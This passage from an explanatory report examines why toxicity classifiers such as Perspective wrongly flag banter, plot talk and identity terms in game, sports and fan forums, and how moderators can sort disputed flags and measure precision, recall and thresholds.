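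The misreading may start with the instructions given to annotators. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme behind Perspective joined these conditions with "or", so an annotator could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. "That shot was disgusting, you absolute freak" might strike a stranger as rude, but few people would expect it to drive anyone away. An annotator could therefore label it toxic even if it didn't meet the definition that moderators read.

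By contrast, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of otome game communities, does not label language toxic for rudeness alone. It defines non-toxic language as "not likely to drive others away". The two lead annotators had each played these games for more than six years, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two experienced players who worked out the rules together would be expected to agree, so the kappa shows that their labels were consistent but not that other players would accept them.

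It is less clear how much difference insiders make. In a trial round for the Dota 2 data, Weld and colleagues used four annotators who played games and two who didn't. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.785 among the players and 0.755 among all six. The researchers attributed the gap to the non-players' limited knowledge of the game and had only players label the full set. That was a sensible precaution, but the difference is small and two non-players are too few to represent outsiders. Kappa also measures only how much annotators agree, so it can't be used to tell which group was right.

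*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison from outside gaming, collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Annotators who belonged to the group mentioned in a post disagreed with outsiders on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, though they tended to rate posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Outsiders' labels can therefore teach a classifier to miss abuse as well as to flag harmless text. The 27.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for fan forums, because fans of a game are not an identity group in the same sense and most of these posts began as machine-written statements about minorities.

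For Perspective itself, nobody outside Jigsaw can settle the question, because it did not document who the annotators were.

Researchers can test where a classifier's errors come from by having community members and outsiders label the same comments without the thread. If the two groups disagree, the outsiders' labels are a likely source of error. The members then label the comments again with the thread visible. Where they change a label, the text alone was not enough to judge the comment, and better labels for isolated comments would not have helped.

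Asking separately whether a comment is rude and whether it would make someone leave also shows how many comments are flagged for meeting only one of those criteria.

### Missing context

Perspective scores each comment on its own, so the same words get the same score in a knitting group and in a wrestling forum. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that it scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from its documentation. If a fan rages for two paragraphs and then writes "anyway, great game, same again next week", the friendly ending may not affect the score.

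Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that toxicity arises when an audience sees a norm being broken and feels stress or disruption as a result, and that no text is toxic by itself. In their view, a detector without information about the audience and its norms is measuring the wrong thing. This is a position paper, and a strong version of the claim would be hard to apply to a direct threat, which few audiences would welcome. But the claim fits mock insults, whose toxicity depends on how the target takes them.

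The missing information can be of several kinds:

- **The thread.** In the Dota 2 data, "happy fuck you day" follows "gg" (good game) and is a cheer. "Not a good pudg" contains no toxic word, but after "worst hookshot ever" it reads as a dig at another player.
- **The speaker.** *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked members of three communities whether they would report tweets containing slurs that some of them have reclaimed. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's output was closer to the answers people gave when they assumed that the writer was an outsider. Members of the same community also agreed very little with each other, so knowing the speaker would not settle every case.
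- **The target.** "Useless" may describe a weapon, a referee or the person reading the message. In team games it also matters whether a message goes to teammates or opponents.
- **The state of the game.** Ubisoft's *Large Language Models for Toxicity Detection* (2025) says that the company is working to have "go to the kitchen" recognised as strategy. It is a useful instruction if the map has a kitchen, and a familiar sexist taunt otherwise.
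- **The fictional frame.** *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that violence accounted for 81.5% of the content that OpenAI's moderation service flagged in its tests, including text that only mentioned violent events. It also points to earlier research in which summaries of films with violent scenes had trouble. A plot discussion in a television forum carries the same risk.

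Giving the model more context does not guarantee better judgments. When Yue showed Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth grew. Suvarna and colleagues added surrounding comments to some of their posts, and existing classifiers averaged 59.6% accuracy on those posts, compared with 63.6% on the whole set. GPT-4o wrote the added comments, some of them deliberately hostile, so they may have been harder to judge than a real thread. Human annotators also changed their labels after seeing the added comments, both from toxic to non-toxic and the reverse.

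Adding the missing fact to a comment and scoring it again shows whether the classifier can use that fact. For example, "Who should I kill at the end of chapter two?" could become "In this video game, which character should I kill at the end of chapter two?" If the score drops, supplying the fact is enough. If the score barely moves, the word "kill" is outweighing the context, and adding the thread title to every comment will probably not help.

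### Words for identities

Some of the most harmful false positives involve words for groups of people. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, probably because "gay" often appeared as an insult in the training data and the word itself became a cue. Fans can then be flagged for mentioning their own identity or discussing a gay character. Words like "black" and "white" can also be flagged when they refer to the sides in chess.

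In *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (2023), Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues built a test for game chat. They took 22 sentence patterns from real chat, such as "you play like a" followed by a type of person, and filled them with 46 terms, including "trans", "muslim", "engineer" and "gun". This produced 16,008 artificial lines. Four employees of Ubisoft, the game company behind the study, labelled 1,363 of them, and a statistical model extended their labels to the rest.

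By those labels, 51% of the lines were toxic. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged 14% of the lines, and ToxBuster, Ubisoft's own classifier for game chat, flagged 88%. Even if ToxBuster caught every toxic line, it must also have flagged at least 76% of the harmless ones. Perspective must have missed at least 73% of the toxic lines, so flagging fewer lines does not make it the better model.

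The researchers also calculated a reactivity score for each term. This is the average change in the probability of a toxic label when the term is present and the rest of the sentence is held constant, on a scale from −100 to 100. A high score alone doesn't prove bias, because some terms also affected the human labels. In those labels, "homo" scored 27.6 and "gun" −41.5. A term suggests bias when it affects the model's labels more than the human ones and the model often flags it wrongly. For ToxBuster, this was true of "black", "brown", "asian", "mexican", "muslim" and "trans". Its precision for most of these terms was between 48% and 61%, hardly better than flagging every line.

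A game company cannot use these figures to estimate how often its players are wrongly flagged, because the lines were invented, about half were hostile by design, and ToxBuster classified them without the chat history it normally uses. The study does show that training on game chat does not prevent this bias. A model that learns a game's slang can also learn that its players mostly mention minorities to insult them.

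A community can use the same method to test any word it worries about. It fills ten or twenty sentence patterns from its forum with the suspicious word and with neutral alternatives, then has members label the results. A Batman forum could compare "Dick" with "Bruce", and a rugby forum could compare "hooker" with "winger". If the word raises the classifier's score but members don't label those sentences as more toxic, the classifier gives the word too much weight.

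### What the model was missing

The table lists common errors alongside the information that would have helped the classifier avoid them. A model could learn some of this information in training, but some would have to be supplied with each comment.

| Error | Example | Information the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a violent verb for a threat | "He killed them in the fourth quarter" | That the topic is a match, and labelled sports comments in which "killed" is harmless |
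| Takes rude praise for an insult | "That shot was disgusting" | What the rude word describes, and labels from people who use it as praise |
| Takes anger at a result for an attack | "Burn this club to the ground" | The match that prompted it, and whether the comment targets a person |
| Takes banter for abuse | "You're garbage. Same time tomorrow?" | Who is talking to whom, their history and how the target replies |
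| Takes a plot event for real violence | "I'm so glad she finally poisoned him" | The title of the show or game, and the names of its characters |
| Takes a technical term for a slur or taunt | "Go to the kitchen" | The game's vocabulary, its map and what is happening in the match |
| Takes "you" for hostility | "I recommend you also read this awesome article" | Enough harmless examples that address the reader |
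| Takes an identity for an insult | "I am a gay man" | Harmless examples that use the word, and whether the writer is describing themselves |
| Misses a local insult | "ez" | What the word means in that game, and who has just lost |

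## Deciding which flags are really mistakes

Knowing why a classifier flagged a comment does not settle whether the flag was a mistake. Suppose it flags "you're trash, uninstall" in a game forum. Some members will say that players have always talked like this, and others will say that they wish it would stop. A reviewer who can only choose between "abusive" and "harmless" has to pick a side without recording that there was a dispute. It helps to sort the doubtful flags into three groups instead:

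- **Misreading:** the comment does not mean what the classifier took it to mean.
- **Permitted rudeness:** the comment is as rude as the classifier took it to be, but the community allows that kind of rudeness.
- **Tolerated abuse:** the comment attacks somebody who never agreed to it, and members have stopped objecting because they see such comments every day.

Abuse that everybody recognises needs no sorting, but the other flags are worth separating into groups because they need different fixes. A misreading is a fault in the model or in the information it receives. With permitted rudeness, the model flags language that the community accepts, so a new threshold or a new written policy may be enough. With tolerated abuse, the classifier is right, and the moderators have to change what they enforce.

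### Four questions about a flagged comment

The reviewer first needs to know what the comment means to insiders. Two community members who know the game, sport or show read the comment in its thread, without seeing the classifier's score. Each then restates it in plain words. If both restate "she murdered that ball" as "she hit a home run", the flag was a mistake and the reviewer can stop there. If their versions differ, the comment is ambiguous even to insiders, and asking the writer may be quickest.

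If the plain version is still rude, the next question is who, if anyone, it targets. A comment can have more than one target. For example, a joke about women that one man sends another also reaches every woman who reads the thread.

Then the reviewer checks whether the target is taking part in the banter. Useful signs are that the target was already trading insults with the writer, replies in kind or suggests another game. The gaming platform Faceit applies a similar test to live matches. In PC Gamer's *AI is listening*, Faceit's Maria Laura Scuri says the company's AI moderator, Minerva, checks whether the other players fall silent or react badly. Silence is weaker evidence in a forum, where the target may not have seen the comment. Laughter can mislead too, since some people laugh along to avoid making things worse. When a comment targets a group, one member cannot agree to it for the rest.

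Finally, the reviewer looks for the rule that applies. A forum may permit trash talk between players, but Reddit expects every forum to follow its site-wide policies as well. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which about half of Reddit's forums had no written rules. When a forum has none, moderators' past decisions on similar comments are the best guide available.

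Rudeness counts as permitted if the rules don't forbid it and it targets no one, someone who is clearly joining in, or a professional's work. It counts as tolerated abuse if it attacks a person or group that hasn't joined in and the only defence is that everybody talks this way.

The nine comments below are invented, and the sorting assumes that a classifier flagged them all.

| | Misreading | Permitted rudeness | Tolerated abuse |
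|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | "I murdered my brother and took his kingdom" | "You play like a drunk goose. Rematch?" | "Girl on voice chat, so that's a loss" |
| **Sports forum** | "She murdered that ball" | "Our keeper was garbage tonight, drop him" | "You're a worthless human being and I hope your career is over" |
| **Fandom** | "So glad he finally strangled the duke" | "The finale was moronic and the writers should be ashamed" | "You like that couple? You're sick. Get out of this fandom" |

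In the game row, the brother is a character in a strategy game about medieval families, so the comment describes successful play. The goose insult is aimed at a real member, but it is acceptable because the two play most nights and the target replied "the goose accepts". If the target had joined yesterday and never answered, the same words would belong in the last column. "Girl on voice chat" contains no rude words, but other women in the match learn from it what to expect if they speak. The woman it refers to did not start the joke, though regulars may call it a running joke.

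The sports forum lets members criticise professionals harshly, and the remark about the goalkeeper concerns one night's play. But the last comment in that row went directly to a player who had missed a penalty. The problem is that every player gets messages like that after a defeat, as fans themselves might point out.

The duke is a fictional character. The finale's writers are real people, but the comment attacks their work, and this forum allows scathing reviews. The member told to get out had only said which romantic pairing they liked. Other members may see the reply as a routine exchange in a long feud between rival fan groups, but someone who joined last week sees a stranger calling them sick.

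### What removal records show about local rules

When no written rule fits, a moderator can look at what moderators have removed before. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did this for 100 large Reddit forums, using about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained one classifier per forum to tell its removed comments from those left up, then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers. This let them estimate whether, for example, moderators of a science forum would also have removed a comment taken down from a basketball forum. They grouped forums whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments into topics, and read ten comments from each topic to identify the norm they broke.

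They found eight norms shared by nearly all the forums, 21 shared by groups of forums and 15 specific to single forums. The widely shared norms forbid personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, and racist or homophobic hate speech. One of them also forbids telling people that they are too sensitive. "Stop crying, it's only banter" is a common answer to a complaint, and this evidence suggests that moderators across most of Reddit would tend to remove a crude version of it.

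The study offers little evidence that sports or fandom forums share rules about banter. One group of six forums was mostly about games, including World of Warcraft and Overwatch, but its distinctive norms concerned things like illegal streams, item trading and personal anecdotes. The forums for American football, anime, Game of Thrones and League of Legends were in a group of 43 that also contained r/politics and r/depression. A moderator can't assume that another sports forum's exemptions will suit their own.

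Not every removed comment is abusive. Some forums removed comments that only said thank you, so a classifier trained on those removals as examples of abuse would learn that gratitude is toxic. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, meanwhile, emerged as a distinct norm violation in only one group, made up of three picture and video forums, but few people would conclude that it was harmless everywhere else.

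The method also has weaknesses that matter when checking an automatic filter. The classifiers relied on the wording of comments, so some of their agreement may come from shared word cues. The removals include those made by AutoModerator, so if a keyword rule wrongly removed fan talk for ten months, those removals would look like a norm against fan talk. The three people who named the norms read the comments without their threads. They could not interpret 32 of the 100 topics, and they suggest this was partly because they were outsiders.

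Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removals to find the phrases that moderators in each forum respond to. Their model splits a comment into two pieces at random, scores them separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because it learns to score fragments, it can later rate a short phrase by itself, from 0 to 1, for each forum. A score of about 0.5 is neutral, since moderators had removed half the training comments.

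"Holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics, 0.78 in r/Games and 0.84 in r/history. The games forum was stricter about this phrase than the politics forum, so it would have been wrong to assume that gamers there accept swearing. Direct insults such as "you are an idiot" scored high in most forums and averaged 0.84 as a group, while milder digs such as "you have no idea" averaged 0.56. Communities differed in how much they tolerated, but the typical large forum did not treat calling someone an idiot as ordinary conversation.

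Many of the high scores had nothing to do with abuse. In r/fantasyfootball, where members pick imaginary teams of real players, the phrase "thinking about starting" scored high, probably because the forum bans separate threads about one's own team. In r/Games, the names of some game companies also scored high, and when the researchers read the comments, they found that many were complaints about those companies. The written rules would not have revealed all of these patterns. ChatGPT predicted removals in r/Games better with the forum's official rules, but a model trained on the forum's past removals still did much better.

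A model trained on past removals can also learn to flag too many comments. Kim and colleagues generated 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", and 16 of their 60 forum classifiers predicted removal for every one. They also report that in 16% of forums, moderators had removed more than 90% of real comments mentioning "mod". But the researchers had balanced their data so that half the comments were removals, while on Reddit only about 5% are. The 90% seems to come from the balanced data. If so, adjusting to Reddit's actual rate divides the 9-to-1 odds of removal by 19, and the real removal rate would be about 32%, which is still high but far from a ban on the word.

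A reviewer can learn even less from a comment that stayed up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated that 6.25% of comments on 97 popular forums broke the eight widely shared norms in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020–21. Moderators had removed only one in twenty of those comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were least likely to act on politically inflammatory comments and on misogyny and vulgarity. They may never have seen many of the comments they left up, so a forum's history of leaving such comments up may reflect its moderators' workload more than the community's values.

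### Separating criticism from abuse in football

In sport, many disputed flags are on posts about professionals who are not part of the conversation. *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (Vidgen, Chung and colleagues, 2022) defines what counts as abuse in these cases. The team, at the Alan Turing Institute, collected 2.3 million English tweets directed at Premier League players between August 2021 and January 2022. Two of the researchers read a random sample and labelled 2,976 tweets.

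| Label | What it covers | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Support, praise or encouragement | 57.0% |
| Neutral | No clear stance, or too ambiguous to tell | 27.0% |
| Critical | Substantive criticism of what a player did, on or off the pitch | 12.5% |
| Abusive | Threats, insults, mockery or belittling of a player | 3.5% |

Tweets containing profanity can be positive or abusive. In the study's examples, which the researchers made up to resemble real tweets, "I fucking love you" is labelled positive and "you are a fucking cheat" abusive. "Pathetic performance. Please come back better" is labelled critical. The abusive tweets tended to attack a player's character or personality, while most critical ones were about performances. Critical tweets outnumbered abusive ones by more than three to one, so a classifier that confuses the two can produce many false positives.

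Some tweets are hard to classify. One tells a player to "shut up dummy" and calls him an "overrated diver", meaning that he pretends to have been fouled. This could be read as abuse or as a rude but genuine opinion of how he plays. The researchers handled such cases by writing one definition into guidelines and applying it throughout, which makes the labels consistent, though people can still disagree with them. When they labelled a larger set for training, nearly half of the tweets in each round needed an expert's decision, for example because the crowd workers disagreed.

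Perspective did fairly well on the sample, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over abusive and non-abusive tweets. A program that flags nothing would get about 0.5, and the team's own football model reached 0.82. We can't tell from these scores how often Perspective mistook criticism for abuse, because flagging too many tweets or too few could produce the same macro-F1.

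A fan forum can borrow the distinction between a player's conduct and the player's worth as a person, but it also needs to consider who will read the comment. Every tweet in the study tagged a player or replied to one. "Our keeper was garbage tonight" is a complaint among fans when it's posted on a forum the goalkeeper never visits, but if a fan sends it to his account, he receives it along with any others like it that evening.

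A reviewer who judges comments one at a time can easily miss how abuse accumulates on one person. Of the 44,907 users who sent tweets that the football model classed as abusive, 82% sent only one, yet half of all the abusive tweets were directed at 12 players.

More recent monitoring gives an idea of how often human reviewers confirm a flag. FIFA (2026), football's world governing body, scanned more than 6 million posts during the group stage of the 2026 World Cup. It sent 225,000 to human reviewers, who found 89,000 abusive, or about 40%. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *FIFA'dan Dünya Ruh Sağlığı Günü kapsamında sosyal medyada ırkçılık raporu*, reviewers checked 477,000 posts over the whole tournament and confirmed 240,000 as abusive, or about half. FIFA scanned roughly 17 million posts in total, so the 237,000 rejected flags were only about 1.4% of the posts not found abusive.

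The figures do not include reviewers' reasons for rejecting the other half. Some may have been jokes that the system misclassified, and others harsh criticism that FIFA allows. Confirmed abuse was still widespread. Ammon News' *More than half of monitored players and officials received abusive messages* (2026) reports that 812 of the 1,606 people monitored received at least one abusive message. Comparisons with the previous tournament need care. Around the 2022 final, FIFA flagged more than 45,000 posts for review and reported 1,239 to the platforms, but reporting a post is a further step after finding it abusive, so the system's precision can't be calculated from those two numbers.

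### The dispute over banter

People rarely argue for long about a misread joke once someone has explained it. They disagree for longer about where permitted rudeness ends and tolerated abuse begins. Some argue that members define their own norms, and that outsiders who call their banter harmful have misunderstood it. Others argue that hostility can drive out newcomers and the people it targets even when regulars tolerate it, so a community's acceptance is weak evidence that the hostility is harmless.

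#### Evidence that members should decide

League of Legends, a battle game usually played by two teams of five, once let its players judge each other. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes the system, called the Tribunal, which the developer, Riot Games, introduced in May 2011. Players could report someone after a match. Once a player had collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot put up to five of those matches into a case. Volunteer players reviewed the full chat, the scoreboard and the reporters' comments, with names removed, and decided by majority vote whether to punish or pardon. Blackburn and Kwak collected 1.46 million of these cases.

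The Tribunal shows that a community which swears a lot can still have standards and apply them on a large scale. It also suggests that insiders consider more than the wording. The researchers scored the accused players' chat by how pleasant its words were, from 1 to 9. Punished players averaged 5.73 and pardoned players 5.78. Given a random punished player and a random pardoned one, a model that used only chat features could identify the punished player about 72% of the time. Adding reports and match statistics raised this to 80%. The pleasantness score was crude, so jurors may have noticed hostility in the chat that it missed, but they had much more evidence than a list of rude words.

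Kwak and Blackburn (2014), in *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game*, compared the language of accused players with that of ordinary opponents. The two groups shared 867 of their 1,000 most-used words, including "fucking". They conclude that a warning system has to allow some trash talk, which they regard as part of what makes a competitive game absorbing. The accused players often differed in that their language changed during the match. At some point they stopped apologising, praising teammates and discussing strategy. A moderator reading only one message would not see this change.

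Critics of this view can object that players who had quit because of the abuse were unlikely to be reviewing cases. The threshold of hundreds of reports also meant that the Tribunal dealt with persistent offenders and did not rule on isolated nasty remarks. The overlap in vocabulary shows that ordinary players swore, but not how the people they swore at felt about it.

#### Evidence that tolerance can hide harm

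Blackburn and Kwak cite research in which victims of hostile play sometimes left the game and offenders sometimes saw nothing wrong with their behavior. Scuri of Faceit told PC Gamer that toxicity accounted for 30% of departures from the platform in 2018 and 20% in 2024, based on the reasons players gave. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many players left. But if a fifth of those who leave blame toxicity, asking only those who stayed will understate the harm.

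Local norms can also be bad. *Incels on Reddit* (Gillett and Suzor, 2021) examines communities of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit has a long history of hosting forums that encourage violence against women, and it leaves most enforcement to volunteer moderators drawn from the forums themselves. Local acceptance isn't enough to make a comment harmless, because by that standard the most hostile forum on the site would have the fewest abusive comments.

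Defenders of local norms can fairly answer some of these objections. A forum built around resentment of women is a poor guide to a rugby forum. Faceit's figures do not separate slurs and deliberate sabotage from two friends calling each other garbage, and a strict classifier is likely to flag the friends by mistake. Overzealous moderation can push people out too, and the drag queens whose tweets Perspective scored as toxic belong to a group such tools are supposed to protect.

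None of these studies tracked newcomers to a fan forum to see whether banter made them leave, which would be the most useful evidence. The existing evidence supports giving members the final say on what a comment means, because outsiders often misread it. It gives much less support to letting regulars alone decide whether a comment does harm. A forum reviewing borderline flags should therefore include recent arrivals and members of the groups the comments mention, and ask them separately, since a newcomer may not want to contradict a long-serving moderator.

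#### How the decision changes the error count

Suppose a forum reviews 100 flags and finds 40 misreadings, 25 cases of permitted rudeness, 10 of tolerated abuse and 25 of abuse that everybody recognises. If only misreadings count as errors, 40% of the flags are wrong. If permitted rudeness also counts, as it should when the forum wants a tool that enforces its own rules, 65% are wrong. Moderators who also count the tolerated abuse as errors would report 75%, and might then adjust the classifier until it missed those ten comments. Publishing all four counts lets readers see which definition produced the error rate.

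## Measuring the error rate and choosing a threshold

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, moderators need to label a random sample of comments, which takes several hours. They can't rely on memory, because they will mostly remember the absurd mistakes. They should label the sample before changing the threshold, because otherwise they can't tell whether the change helped.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

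1. Choose a period of several weeks, note the classifier's version and threshold, and score every comment.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged comments and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Mix the two samples, hide the scores, and have at least two insiders label each comment in its thread.
4. Scale the results of each sample up to the group it came from.
5. Calculate precision, false positive rate and recall, each with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
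6. Repeat the calculation for separate topics and events.

Two samples are better than one because abuse is rare. If 2% of a forum's comments are abusive, a random sample of 700 would include only about 14 abusive ones.

In the invented game forum, the classifier flags 650 of the 10,000 comments posted each week. Moderators label 200 of the flagged comments and find 50 abusive, so precision is about 25%. At that rate, roughly 162 of the 650 flagged comments are abusive and 488 are harmless. The moderators also label 500 of the 9,350 unflagged comments and find two abusive, which scales up to about 37 missed abusive comments a week.

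For a share p found among n labelled comments, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval are (p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n). This interval works better than the simpler textbook formula when p is close to 0 or 1.

| Measure | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 25% | 20% to 31% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.3% |
| Recall | 81% | 55% to 94% |

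These 700 labels are enough to measure the false positive rate well, but they give only a rough estimate of recall, which depends on the two abusive comments found in the unflagged sample. Finding none would not have shown that the classifier misses nothing. When none of n sampled comments is abusive, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that would be 0.6% of the unflagged comments, or 56 missed abusive comments.

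To measure recall more precisely, moderators can label extra comments that scored just below the threshold, where missed abuse is more likely. If they label one comment in 5 there and one in 50 elsewhere, each label counts for 5 comments in the first group and 50 in the second. Yue uses a more elaborate version to measure how toxicity varies across threads, using a model's scores to sample the most informative comments more often for human rating. Because the chance of picking each comment is known, poor scores do not bias the result. Reports from members also reveal missed abuse, but they give only a minimum count, because some abuse goes unreported.

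A language model is a risky substitute for human labellers. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of Yue's news comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd raters, and changed 2.4% of its flags when run again. Even a model that agrees closely with people on a test set can give misleading results. When Yue made seven models flag as many comments as the crowd did, the two that agreed best with the crowd gave the most distorted estimates of how toxicity changes with reply depth.

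The Wilson interval assumes that the comments are independent, but fifty comments from one angry thread provide less information than fifty from different threads. Yue allows for this by resampling whole articles or threads when calculating intervals. A moderator without the software to do that can limit the sample to one or two comments per thread.

### Separating topics and events

An average over several weeks can hide the days when the classifier does worst. The table below splits the same invented week into ordinary days and tournament nights.

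| | Comments | Abusive | Abusive and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary days** | 7,000 | 100 | 80 | 140 | 36% | 2% |
| **Tournament nights** | 3,000 | 100 | 80 | 350 | 19% | 12% |
| **Whole week** | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% | 5% |

On tournament nights, about one harmless comment in eight gets flagged. Abuse is also more common then, which would normally raise precision, but wrong flags increase even more, so precision falls. A moderator who saw only the weekly rate of 5% might find the tool tolerable, but members who post mainly during tournaments would have good reason to disagree.

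Each subgroup needs its own sample. Labelling 100 flags from each kind of day gives a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many labels. The few topics or events that members complain about are a sensible place to start.

### The chess channel

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, citing "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours without giving a more specific reason. Radić suspected a phrase like "black against white" was responsible.

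In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested whether hate speech classifiers make that kind of mistake. They collected 681,995 comments from 8,818 videos on five chess channels, including Radić's, and ran two classifiers on them, one trained on tweets and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. For each classifier, they then labelled 100 randomly chosen comments that it had flagged.

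The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the 681,995 comments, or about 8,500. Of the 100 sampled flags, 87 were wrong, 5 were right and 8 were unclear. If the sample is typical, about 7,400 of the 8,500 flags were false. The Wilson interval for 87 in 100 is 79% to 92%, or between about 6,700 and 7,900 false flags. Nearly all of the comments were presumably harmless, so the false positive rate was only about 1.1%.

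Almost every flag in the review queue would be a mistake. A chess fan could expect about one flag for every 90 harmless comments, though a fan who often wrote sentences like "White's attack on Black is brutal", an example from the study, would probably be flagged more often.

The second classifier flagged 0.43% of the comments, about 2,900, and 82 of its 100 sampled flags were wrong. That suggests about 2,400 false flags, a third as many as the first classifier. The samples also suggest that each classifier correctly flagged a little over 400 comments, but these estimates are based on only 5 and 15 correct flags, so the true numbers could differ a lot. On this evidence, the second classifier was the better choice for chess, even though its precision was also very low.

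Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh's study shows that ordinary chess talk can fill a queue with false flags. They did not label unflagged comments, so nobody can calculate recall from the study. It also can't explain why YouTube blocked Radić, because they tested other classifiers on viewers' comments, whereas YouTube acted against the channel.

### Why precision depends on prevalence

Precision was low in the chess study largely because there was so little hate speech to find. The formula is:

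precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the share of all comments that are abusive and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged, whether abusive or harmless. A classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.0375), or 0.84, in a chat where 25% of messages are abusive. In a forum where 2% are abusive, its precision is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or 0.25. If only 0.5% are abusive, precision falls to 0.07.

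This helps explain why Perspective can look precise in hostile game chat and imprecise in a calmer fan forum. Its precision was 73% to 75% on chat from two Ubisoft games but 25% on otome forums on Reddit, according to *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*. That paper's figures imply that about 4% of the forum posts were toxic. If the same share of For Honor's chat had been toxic, and Perspective's recall had stayed at 38% and its false positive rate at about 4%, its precision there would have been 28%. The difference in prevalence could therefore account for most of the gap in precision, although the two tests used different labels.

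A classifier can have higher precision in one chat than in another and still wrongly flag a larger share of its harmless messages, if more of that chat is toxic. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) reports tests of language models on chat from two Twitch streamers. Llama's precision was 30% in HasanAbi's chat and 37% in LolTyler1's. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 8% of HasanAbi's sample and 23% of LolTyler1's was toxic, and that Llama wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless messages in HasanAbi's chat and 45% in LolTyler1's.

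Monitoring of athletes shows both effects. During the Paris Olympics, World Athletics (2024) scanned 355,873 posts and comments, sent 34,040 to human reviewers and confirmed 809 as abusive, for a precision of 2.4%. Anadolu Ajansı reported that reviewers confirmed about half of the flags at the 2026 football World Cup. Confirmed abuse was about six times as common in the football posts, but the athletics system also flagged 9.4% of posts not found abusive, compared with 1.4% in football. Measured in odds, the difference in prevalence explains only about half of the gap in precision. The rest comes from the athletics system flagging posts more broadly, which may have been deliberate.

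Prevalence also varies widely between test sets. Among the human-labelled collections that Yue used, the share of positive labels ranged from about 7.5% for news comments to 43.3% for conversations that researchers had found on the social network Gab by searching for hateful keywords. The labels measured different things, from toxicity to hate speech. A forum can put its own prevalence into the formula to get a first estimate, but it still has to measure the false positive rate on its own comments.

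### Perspective at high thresholds on Reddit

*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) tested every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, to find one that would pick out toxic comments reliably. It used 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people, and counted a comment as toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher.

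At a threshold of 0.9, Perspective's main toxicity score had a precision of 0.51, so about half of its flags were wrong even at that strict setting. The published F1 score implies a recall of about 16%. Perspective's severe toxicity score reached a precision of 0.75 at the same threshold, but its recall was only about 1%.

These precision figures are probably too high for an ordinary forum, because the collection was deliberately built with a smaller share of harmless comments than Reddit has. Kumar and colleagues knew this and made a second check by hand. They called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity. At each of four thresholds, they labelled 200 comments from abusive accounts and 200 from other accounts. The last two columns below multiply the precision they found for abusive accounts by the number of those accounts' comments that passed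 each threshold.

| Severe toxicity threshold | Comments from abusive accounts | Precision | Toxic comments (estimated) | Harmless comments (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 million | 56% | 36 million | 28 million |
| 0.7 | 27 million | 68% | 18 million | 9 million |
| 0.8 | 14 million | 72% | 10 million | 4 million |
| 0.9 | 1.7 million | 79% | 1.3 million | 0.4 million |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would avoid flagging about 24 million harmless comments but miss about 26 million more toxic ones. Kumar and colleagues chose 0.8 for these accounts because they wanted reliable data for research. A moderator with time to review flags might well prefer 0.5.

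For the other accounts, precision peaked at 29%, at a threshold of 0.8. A severe toxicity score of 0.8 was therefore much weaker evidence of abuse when it came from one of these accounts, as the formula would predict if they post abuse less often. A forum could flag repeat offenders at a lower score, but it should count only offences that a moderator has confirmed. Otherwise, a fan whom the classifier wrongly flags once will keep getting flagged because of it.

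The researchers also excluded forums marked as adult, where sexual comments scored high even though members had invited them. They dropped comments shorter than 15 characters, so the results don't cover insults like "ez" or most other short messages in game chat.

### Twitch's AutoMod

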